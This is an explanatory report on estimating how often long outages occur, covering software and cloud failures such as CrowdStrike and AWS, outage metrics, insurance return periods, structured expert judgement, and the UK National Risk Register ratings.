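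Estimates of solar storm frequency are hardly firmer than those for large blackouts. Published estimates of how often a Carrington event occurs differ by a factor of 13, and researchers can't add data by combining records from different places, because such a storm affects the whole Earth. Satellites help a little by recording near misses, such as a storm of similar size that passed Earth in July 2012.

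Unlike records of floods, earthquakes and solar storms, outage records count outages directly. A utility with 20 years of detailed logs can estimate the outage it should expect once every two years without knowing how strong its poles are, how hard the wind blew or how many crews were available. To estimate the outage expected once in 100 years, it also needs the hazard records, and the estimate then includes all the uncertainty in the fragility curves and repair times.

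## How is the likelihood of a long software or cloud outage judged?

Engineers can estimate how much shaking a transformer will survive, but software has no equivalent of ground acceleration or wind speed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software fails because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. Engineers therefore cannot draw a fragility curve for a program or build in a margin of strength.

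Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear. A mistake stays in the program until someone removes it, but does no harm until an input triggers it. Those inputs arrive more or less at random, so a failure rate is still meaningful.

Two generators of the same design usually break down at different times, but identical copies of a program contain the same faults and fail on the same input. A spare copy therefore protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, and β would be close to 1 in the beta-factor model of shared causes. On 15 January 1990, one of AT&T's 114 long-distance telephone switches restarted after a minor problem. The messages it sent afterwards triggered a bug in neighbouring switches running the same software, and the failures spread through the network for nine hours. Until then, according to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches had reportedly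 met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, a rate at which nine hours would take 180 years to accumulate.

A supplier's update can install the same new fault on millions of computers around the world within minutes, even if those computers never communicate with each other. A storm, by contrast, damages one region and leaves others able to help.

### How long would testing take?

Aircraft systems are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a target ten times stricter. At that failure rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, or 114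 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and a program runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a year without failing has a 50% chance of running another year without failing. For a 99% chance, it would need to have already run for 99 years without failing.

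Removing bugs during testing helps less and less, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers had found 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had tested for nearly 12 times as long, but the estimated average time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

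A good track record is also weak evidence. If a company's previous ten products all met a reliability target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or 92%. This estimate assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity between programs.

Planners need 300 years of operation without a long outage to test whether such outages happen less than once a century on average. This is an easier target than aircraft engineers have, but no large system runs unchanged for even a few years.

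Popular software can accumulate operating hours much faster. If 8.5 million computers run the same program, they complete 3 billion hours in about 15 days. However, these hours are evidence only about the version the computers ran and the inputs they received. The count starts again after an update, and if every computer receives the same faulty file at once, the 8.5 million failures amount to a single failed test.

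### Programs written separately

One way to avoid shared faults is to have several teams write the same program and use the answer that most versions give. If three versions failed independently, two would rarely be wrong at the same time.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs, all written independently to the same specification, on a million test inputs each. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

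Some programs contained similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason why programs fail together, which applies even if the teams make entirely different mistakes. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If every input is equally hard, both fail on one input in a million. If all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time, both fail on one input in 10,000.

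*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that using separate versions of a program still gives some gain in reliability over a single version. Cost used to be the main obstacle, but AI can now write extra versions cheaply. People have begun to experiment with this, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). An analyst would still have to measure how often the versions fail together.

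### What 99.99% availability leaves out

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage from large data centres, and they usually describe reliability as the percentage of time a service is available. An availability of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but very different patterns of outages can produce that average.

| Length of each outage | How often it occurs |
|---|---|
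| 1 minute | Every week |
| 53 minutes | Every year |
| 8.8 hours | Every 10 years |
| 3.7 days | Every 100 years |

A service with the last pattern would probably show 100% availability for decades.

The uptime percentage in a contract is usually the level below which the provider refunds part of the customer's bill. It is not a forecast, and the refund may be tiny compared with the customer's losses.

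Average downtime across all users can also be low even when a few of them have long outages. Gmail averaged 10 to 15 minutes of downtime a month in 2008, but an unlucky user could have lost about 71.5 hours of service over the year, according to *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (2013).

### Why average repair time misleads

Many companies track their mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average length of their incidents. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) argued against this measure using the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which then held almost 10,000 public reports of software incidents from 613 organisations. Most incidents were short, but a few were very long, and this pattern was consistent across companies.

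In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, Davidovič used simulations to test whether average incident length would reveal a real improvement. He took incident records from three companies, repeatedly split each company's incidents into two random groups, and shortened every incident in one group. The improved group's average still came out higher than the other group's in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations for the three companies, according to results quoted in Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*. A few very long incidents in the improved group could outweigh all the time saved on the rest. The error rate was lowest for the company with the most data, which had 2,186 incidents, and highest for a company with only 350.

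Nash's team repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and MTTR moved in the wrong direction about a third of the time. If MTTR cannot reliably show an improvement in ordinary incidents, it is no use for estimating how often a three-day outage will happen.

Even an accurate average outage length describes the operator's experience better than the user's. Brooker (2026) explains that users are more likely to encounter a long outage because it lasts longer. Suppose a service has 99 outages of one minute and one of ten hours. The operator's average is about seven minutes, but the ten-hour outage accounts for 86% of the downtime. Someone who tries the service at a random moment of downtime will encounter an outage whose full length averages 8.6 hours.

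Reported durations are an unreliable guide to an outage's severity. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) examined 591 incidents that the internet company Cloudflare reported in 2025. The longest "critical" incident lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes, the longest "major" one about 6 days, and the longest "minor" one about 18 days. The 18-day incident was a compatibility problem with a storage service, not an 18-day loss of the service. Nash found no meaningful correlation between duration and severity in the VOID data. A curve fitted to every reported duration would therefore mix total failures with minor faults that engineers left until later.

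The same difficulty with extremes affects the largest collection of cloud data. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) combines reports from operators and users with the number of players online in games, for various periods between 2007 and 2024, and compares these data with older records of computer failures. The median failure was no shorter than in the older data, but the 95th percentile, the duration that only one failure in 20 exceeds, was 4 to 10 times shorter. The paper does not go beyond the 95th percentile because each service had at most a few hundred failures, so the comparison does not cover outages lasting several days, which are far beyond that point.

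Operators and users also disagree about which events count. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, reported four major failures in the year studied, but only two of them matched a spike in user complaints. The official record is limited too, because AWS promises a public summary only for failures with a broad and significant impact and guarantees to keep it online for five years.

### Fixing the fault and restoring the users

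On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The software crashed the computers when it tried to read a value that did not exist. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

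Withdrawing the file did not repair most of these computers, because they crashed each time they started and could not download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. If a company has 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes, the work takes 50 hours. The length of the outage depended on the number of workers, as it does after storm damage. Six days later, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 97% of its earlier level. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system had to catch up after the computers were running again.

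The AWS outage of October 2025 also lasted much longer than its original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a timing error in northern Virginia erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses. One copy was unusually slow and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. Running several copies, a precaution against another kind of failure, made this one possible.

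Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines it managed. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, but there were so many that attempts timed out and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, much as grid operators reconnect customers in small blocks.

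Most services were back to normal 14.5 hours after the start, and the last data-warehouse customers regained service after 28 hours. Fixing the original fault took less than a fifth of the 14.5 hours. Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout, so the length of the outage also depended on what each customer was using.

Earlier records contained little evidence that an outage this long could happen. In *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021), 80% of the AWS failures that users reported lasted less than an hour, and the longest lasted six hours.

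### The outages of 2026

Microsoft had a larger outage on 12 and 13 November 2026, which affected email, Teams and dozens of other services for more than 24 hours (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). Microsoft blamed a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and an unrelated shortage of server capacity. ServerNews' *Microsoft 364* (2026) reports that the failure reached more than 70 countries and that over 430 million people use the affected products, though not all of them lost service.

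Whether this outage counts as long, meaning a day or more, depends on the service. Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail*, reported that business email traffic was 85% below normal for nearly 18 hours, then rose to 19% above normal as delayed messages arrived. Electricity customers cannot recover a lost day of supply in this way, so an hour without email may do less harm than an hour without power. However, 18 hours is about 20 years' worth of the downtime allowed at 99.99% availability.

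Physical damage caused some of the other outages on Haranas's list, so an estimate of cloud reliability has to include power failures and war as well as bugs. In March, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and water from firefighting did further harm. More drone activity disrupted the sites weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other data centres. In October, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres. A mistake in the control settings contributed to a disruption of about six hours, which affected banks, courts and hospitals.

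### What makes an outage last for days?

Most large software failures start with a change that engineers can reverse. Talluri and colleagues found that configuration errors were the main cause of outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services in 2020, and by a wide margin the main cause of outages that affected several regions. The companies gave no cause for nearly half of all outages. In February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses. Engineers reversed the change and restored the service within about six hours.

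Reversing a change does not restore service if the data is gone. In April 2022 a maintenance script at the software company Atlassian deleted the sites of 775 customers. Atlassian had backups but no quick way to restore so many individual customers, and some waited two weeks. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre shut down hundreds of public systems, many of them for weeks. The fire also destroyed a storage system for civil servants' files that had no outside backup, so some of those files were permanently lost.

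A recovery can also stall if the repair tools depend on the service that failed. During the 2025 AWS outage, engineers had to repair some internal tools before they could continue, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. When Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres from the internet in October 2021, this also disabled the tools its engineers would normally have used to reconnect them. They had to go to the data centres in person, and the outage lasted about six hours.

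Attacks can combine all these problems, because an attacker can choose to destroy backups and repair tools as well as the main system. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days.

An analyst can estimate how often a multi-day outage will occur by multiplying the frequency of large failures by the share that cannot be reversed quickly. If a provider has one large failure a year and 2% of such failures cannot be reversed quickly, it would have a multi-day outage about once every 50 years. The frequency of large failures can be estimated from experience, but the share is much harder to estimate because it depends on backups and recovery procedures that outsiders cannot inspect and that companies rarely test at full scale.

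### How insurers set return periods

Insurers need to estimate the likelihood of a long cloud outage because one outage could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Rules in the European Union and Britain require insurers to hold enough capital to survive losses so large that they have only a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in a given year.

Most insurers rely on specialist modelling firms. A typical model lists possible outages at each major provider, with a frequency and duration for each. It estimates which insured companies use each provider and how much they would lose per hour, then subtracts the losses that their policies do not cover. Many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours. The model then simulates many thousands of years and ranks them by total claims to find the loss that only one year in 200 exceeds.

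The result is the return period of a financial loss, not of an outage. A three-day failure at a small provider could cost less than a one-day failure at AWS. If insurers doubled the waiting period in their policies, the 200-year loss would fall even though cloud services were no more reliable.

Estimates of how often the longest outages occur come mostly from extrapolation and expert judgement. Suppose a modeller has 15 years of records for each of four providers, with six outages in total longer than ten hours and none longer than three days. Each provider then has an outage longer than ten hours about once in ten years. If durations have a Pareto tail, each has one longer than three days about once in 72 years with α = 1, or once in 518 years with α = 2. The records are consistent with both values, because 60 provider-years without a three-day outage rule out only frequencies above about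 once in 20 years.

The cost of a long outage is easier to estimate than its likelihood. In 2018 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses about $15 billion, of which insurers would pay up to $3 billion. These are the losses if the outage happens, so an insurer still needs to estimate separately how often to expect one.

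AIR sold risk models to insurers, and members of Lloyd's sell cyber insurance, so both organisations could gain if businesses worried more about cloud outages. But insurers also have reasons to estimate the risk accurately, since they could be ruined if they underestimate it, and if they overestimate it they lose customers to cheaper rivals and hold more capital than they need.

Storm models are based on much better data than outage models. The official record of Atlantic hurricanes goes back to 1851 and includes about 300 landfalls in the United States. Modellers can also use the physics of storms, engineering studies of buildings, and claims from dozens of past disasters. They still disagree about the most extreme hurricanes, but they can check their models against many large storms.

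Cloud modellers have less than 20 years of relevant history and few large losses to learn from, and providers change their systems constantly. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, with insurance covering only 10% to 20%. Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages, so it had a commercial interest. The UK government has the same shortage of data when it rates a "digital resilience failure" in its national risk assessment.

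Insurers also have fewer ways to spread outage risk. A single cloud failure could affect an insurer's customers in both Florida and Japan, which a single storm is unlikely to do. Estimates of a "200-year" hurricane loss are based on far more evidence than estimates of a "200-year" cloud loss, although the two may look equally precise in an insurer's accounts.

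## How do experts put a number on a failure that has never happened?

Great Britain has never had a total shutdown of its electricity grid, but its system operator, NESO, must plan for one. By the end of 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60% of national demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. The country has had a national grid for about 90 years, so by the rule of three, its record excludes only total shutdowns more frequent than about once in 30 years.

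When there are few or no past failures to count, analysts often ask experts for estimates. In structured expert judgement, they test how reliable each expert is and combine the answers by a fixed rule.

### From a question to a number

Procedures vary, but the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has most of the usual steps:

1. The analysts define the event precisely enough that everyone would agree on whether it had happened. "A major blackout" is too vague, but "loss of supply to every customer in Great Britain at once" is not.
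2. They break the event into stages that experts can judge separately.
3. Each expert privately gives three values for each quantity: a best estimate, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.
4. The experts do the same for test questions whose answers only the analysts know.
5. The group sees everyone's answers without names and discusses them. Each expert then answers again in private.
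6. The analysts combine the final answers.

The discussion exposes misunderstandings, and the private second round reduces the pressure to agree with senior colleagues.

Informal methods of gathering expert estimates can fail badly. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large nuclear safety study that first relied mainly on in-house experts and its own staff, and reviewers strongly criticised the results. The analysts started again with about 40 experts from universities, consultancies and national laboratories, trained them in judging probabilities, and interviewed them individually. The experts gave about 1,000 probability distributions. Reviewers were much happier with these, although their approval does not show that the distributions were accurate.

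### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of weighting experts, the classical model, in the 1980s. It gives each expert two scores based on the test questions. The first is statistical accuracy:

P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions. An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. These expected shares are pᵢ, and the actual shares are sᵢ. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table assumes ten questions, with half the true values on each side of the expert's best estimates.

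| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy is too low can get zero weight. Accuracy usually affects the weight more because it varies more between experts. An expert would have to give ranges about half as wide to double their informativeness, whereas the first expert in the table has an accuracy score more than 300 times the third's.

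The analysts then average the experts' probability distributions, not the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities.

### How well do the methods work?

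*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy (p < 0.05). The paper also compares ways of weighting the experts' forecasts, using about 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Cooke's performance-based weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

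This is better evidence than an earlier comparison, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the earlier comparison scored the forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights.

However, Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights in the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges. Their statistical accuracy was slightly worse (0.43 versus 0.54 on average). That trade-off may not suit a planner who worries mainly about extreme values outside the range.

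Critics also doubt that a few test questions can identify the best experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which weighting experts equally did about as well as weighting them by their test results. It also cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, while a typical panel answers 10 to 15 questions.

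Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. By luck alone, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The differences are therefore real, but the weights given to experts in any one study can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts each got anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions were used to set the weights.

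The case for asking a group of experts is stronger than the case for any particular way of weighting their answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of natural resource management in which pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved them further. Fame is a poor basis for choosing the group. Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

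Making the group larger does not reliably help either. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that experts' percentage errors have a very fat tail, so a few enormous errors dominate the average. When analysts averaged the experts' best guesses in the 49 studies, the average error was about 1,470 times the true value. It fell to 3.8 times the true value when they combined the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and to 2.2 times with Cooke's weights.

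None of these tests covers very small probabilities. An expert whose 90% ranges are excellent may still be unable to tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 one.

### A panel on whole-grid blackouts

In *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, Bell, Bedford and colleagues (2020) applied these methods to the total shutdown of a large power system. They believed this was the first such use for grid resilience. They thought experts would find it very hard to judge the probability of a total shutdown directly, so they drew an event tree starting from four warning conditions: low frequency, low voltage, overloaded equipment and oscillations. The experts judged how likely operators were to correct each problem, and how likely an uncorrected problem was to spread and collapse the grid.

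Eleven experts, including network operators, protection engineers, a power station operator and an academic, met for a day and a half. The test questions came from past incidents on the same grid. Three experts changed their best estimates substantially after discussing one question. On another, the group reached no consensus, and two experts made their ranges much wider.

Bell and colleagues kept the probabilities confidential, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a warning condition occurs ten times a year, operators fail to correct one in 100, one in 20 of those starts a cascade, and one cascade in ten collapses the whole grid. A total shutdown would then occur once in 2,000 years on average. If each of the three true probabilities were three times the experts' estimate, it would occur about once in 74 years.

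The most important judgement was whether operators would correct a problem in time, and not every participant had experience of running a grid. Bell and colleagues also concluded that the workshop was too short and that participants unfamiliar with probabilities found the questions difficult.

Their event tree had no branch that began with high voltage. They knew of no major blackout involving high voltage, and thought that if one occurred, the voltage would probably trip generators and cause one of the other four conditions. Five years later, high voltage drove the Iberian cascade. Generators tripped, as predicted, but the tree's main safeguard against low frequency was to disconnect customers, which can push excessive voltage higher. An expert estimating how often that safeguard fails could easily have overlooked this effect.

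Experts can also help estimate how long an outage would last. Catrinu-Renstrøm and Kjølle, from the Norwegian grid operator Statnett and the research institute SINTEF, combined expert judgement with sparse failure data to model how long transformer outages last.

### Missing branches

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The removed causes belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen by their combined share.

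Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average.

| Group | "Other", full tree | "Other", short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second short tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

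Slovic and colleagues concluded that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind" and described the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That is slightly harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half the share it should have had and the students only about a third. However, the comparison rests on only 29 mechanics in total. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An analyst who leaves out a branch can therefore expect experts to underestimate both the missing part and the total risk.

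### Judging and scoring very small probabilities

People are often overconfident when they give extreme odds. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1 they were right 73% of the time, and at a million to 1 or more, 90% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

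Yet people also tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, members of the public estimated that tornadoes killed 564 people a year in the United States, when the true figure was about 99. So people asked how likely a particular dramatic disaster is may well give too high an answer. A calculation that adds up listed causes may instead be too low because some are missing, so no single correction fixes both errors.

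The result also depends on how the analysts combine the experts' answers. If nine experts put an annual risk at 1 in 10,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 900 and the median is 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the average comes from the tenth expert, who may know something the others don't or may just be reluctant to give very small probabilities.

Forecasters improve with feedback. In a three-year tournament on world politics, thousands of people forecast hundreds of events, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%. But those events were common enough to provide plenty of feedback.

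Suppose one forecaster gives a total blackout a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. The first would put the chance of a decade without a blackout at 90% and the second at 99%, so such a decade does little to show who is right. Across 100 similar grids, the first would expect about ten blackouts in a decade and the second about one, a difference large enough to tell the two estimates apart. Real grids differ too much for a clean test of this kind, and they sometimes fail together.

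A forecast also has to be precise enough to score. If someone in 2005 had predicted "another huge blackout" in North America within ten years, people could argue about whether the 2011 failure in California and Arizona counted. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that most forecasters can make few independent long-term forecasts in their lifetimes. Analysts can instead choose people who did well on short-term questions, but they have to assume that the skill carries over to long-term ones.

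### When the reasoning may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the possibility of a flaw with a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the annual chance of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

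0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 11 in a million

The possible flaw accounts for about ten of the eleven, so a more precise calculation would hardly change the answer, but an independent check of the report's argument could.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into wrong theories, unsuitable models and mistakes in calculation. If the theory, model and calculation are each 99% likely to be sound, the whole argument is about 97% likely to be sound. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, which gives a rough guide to how often scientific arguments fail. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But the estimate comes from biomedical research, and error rates in engineering may differ.

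Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is almost zero, a flaw in the estimate is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because nearly any alternative is higher. Adjusting for possible flaws matters little for ordinary risks. If a report puts the annual chance of a blackout at 1%, but there is a 1% chance that the report is flawed and the risk is really 10%, the combined estimate rises only to 1.09%.

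A harder objection is that the risk if the argument is flawed is itself a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total, with a 1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of failure if an analysis is flawed is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Past experience with similar systems sometimes helps. For Fukushima, assuming a 10% chance that the analysis was flawed, and using the worldwide core damage rate of 1 in 3,000 as the risk if it was, would have raised TEPCO's estimate from one in a million to about 34 in a million. For a failure with no comparable record, the formula is mainly a reason not to take "one in a million" literally.

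### Sabotage and cyber attack

Bell and colleagues left terrorism and other deliberate attacks out of their event tree, although they suggested that a similar exercise could be used to study a grid's weak points. Attacks are harder to treat as a frequency because attackers respond to defences. Unlike a flood, a saboteur can switch to another substation when engineers build a wall around the first.

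Security planners often multiply the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds, but the result can be misleading if attackers respond to new defences. Suppose two sites each have a 5% annual chance of attack and half of attacks succeed, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05 a year. New defences then cut the success rate at the first site to 10%. If attackers kept choosing targets as before, the expected number would fall to 0.03. If they all switched to the second site, it would stay at 0.05. Defending both sites might make attackers give up, and the risk would then fall by more than the calculated amount.

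Attackers can also defeat backups that work well against accidents. Two independent power lines rarely fail by chance on the same day, but a saboteur can cut both at once and can choose the coldest night of the year. An attacker inside a computer network can wait for months and then disable every copy of a system at the same time.

Past attacks are a poor guide to how often future attacks will happen, for similar reasons. They depended on the defences, weapons and politics of the time, and a new war or a newly discovered software flaw can change the danger within days. One successful attack may also inspire others or lead the police to break up the group responsible. A "100-year attack" therefore means very little, and it makes more sense to judge the likelihood over a short period, as the UK government's expert panels do.

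Engineers can still estimate what would happen after an attack. The Berlin arson attack shows how much harm the loss of a cable bridge can do, though not how often someone will set fire to one. A utility can work out which other sites have the same weakness, how many spare parts it would need and how long repairs would take, without knowing who might attack or when.

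## Where do national risk registers rank outages against natural hazards, and is the ranking sound?

Many governments keep a risk register, which lists the worst emergencies their country could face and rates the likelihood and impact of each. These registers put power cuts, floods, pandemics and solar storms on a single scale. One of the most detailed is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It was published in July 2026 and contains 95 entries.

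### How Britain rates a risk

A government department or agency is responsible for each risk. It describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the event that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. It then estimates how much harm that scenario would do and how likely it is to happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for attacks, because threats from attackers change faster, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

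According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), departments base their estimates for accidents and hazards on data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability. Specialists from industry, universities and charities then challenge the scores. The published method has no equivalent of Cooke's test questions, so nobody outside government can tell how accurate these specialists usually are.

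The government publishes each likelihood as one of five bands. If events arrive at random at a constant rate, a chance p within a window of w years corresponds to a return period of:

T = −w / ln(1 − p)

| Likelihood score | Chance within the window | Return period, accidents and hazards (5 years) | Return period, attacks (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | over 2,500 years | over 1,000 years |
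| 2 | 0.2–1% | 500–2,500 years | 200–1,000 years |
| 3 | 1–5% | 97–500 years | 39–200 years |
| 4 | 5–25% | 17–97 years | 7–39 years |
| 5 | over 25% | under 17 years | under 7 years |

An attack and an accident in the same band therefore have different annual frequencies. If both are assigned the same percentage likelihood, the attack is 2.5 times as frequent.

Impact also has five levels. Departments score the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results. The 2025 edition gives examples of what each level means.

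| Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

### Where outages rank

The next table gives the 2026 ratings for the main outages and natural hazards. All of them use the five-year window.

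| Risk | Impact | Chance in five years | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Catastrophic | 5–25% | 17–97 years |
| Water infrastructure failure | Catastrophic | 5–25% | 17–97 years |
| National power outage | Catastrophic | "Low" (1–5% in 2025) | 97–500 years at 1–5% |
| Digital resilience failure | Significant | 5–25% | 17–97 years |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | Significant | 5–25% | 17–97 years |
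| Severe space weather | Significant | 5–25% | 17–97 years |
| Coastal, river and surface water flooding (each) | Significant | 1–5% | 97–500 years |
| Storms | Moderate | 5–25% | 17–97 years |
| Regional power outage | Moderate | 1–5% | 97–500 years |

Outages rank at least as high as most natural hazards. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (Business Continuity Institute, 2026) identifies water failure and a pandemic as the two most severe risks on the list. A national power outage is rated catastrophic, unlike any flood, storm, earthquake or solar storm. The government thinks severe space weather is more likely than a national power outage but would do less harm.

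The UK government rated the likelihood of a national power outage at 1–5% in 2023, according to The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*, and listed no change to that rating in 2025. Its 2026 guide describes the likelihood only as "low", which may not mean 1–5%. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers one English county, uses "low" for 0.2–1% and "medium" for 1–5%. On that scale, a "low" likelihood would mean a return period of 500 to 2,500 years.

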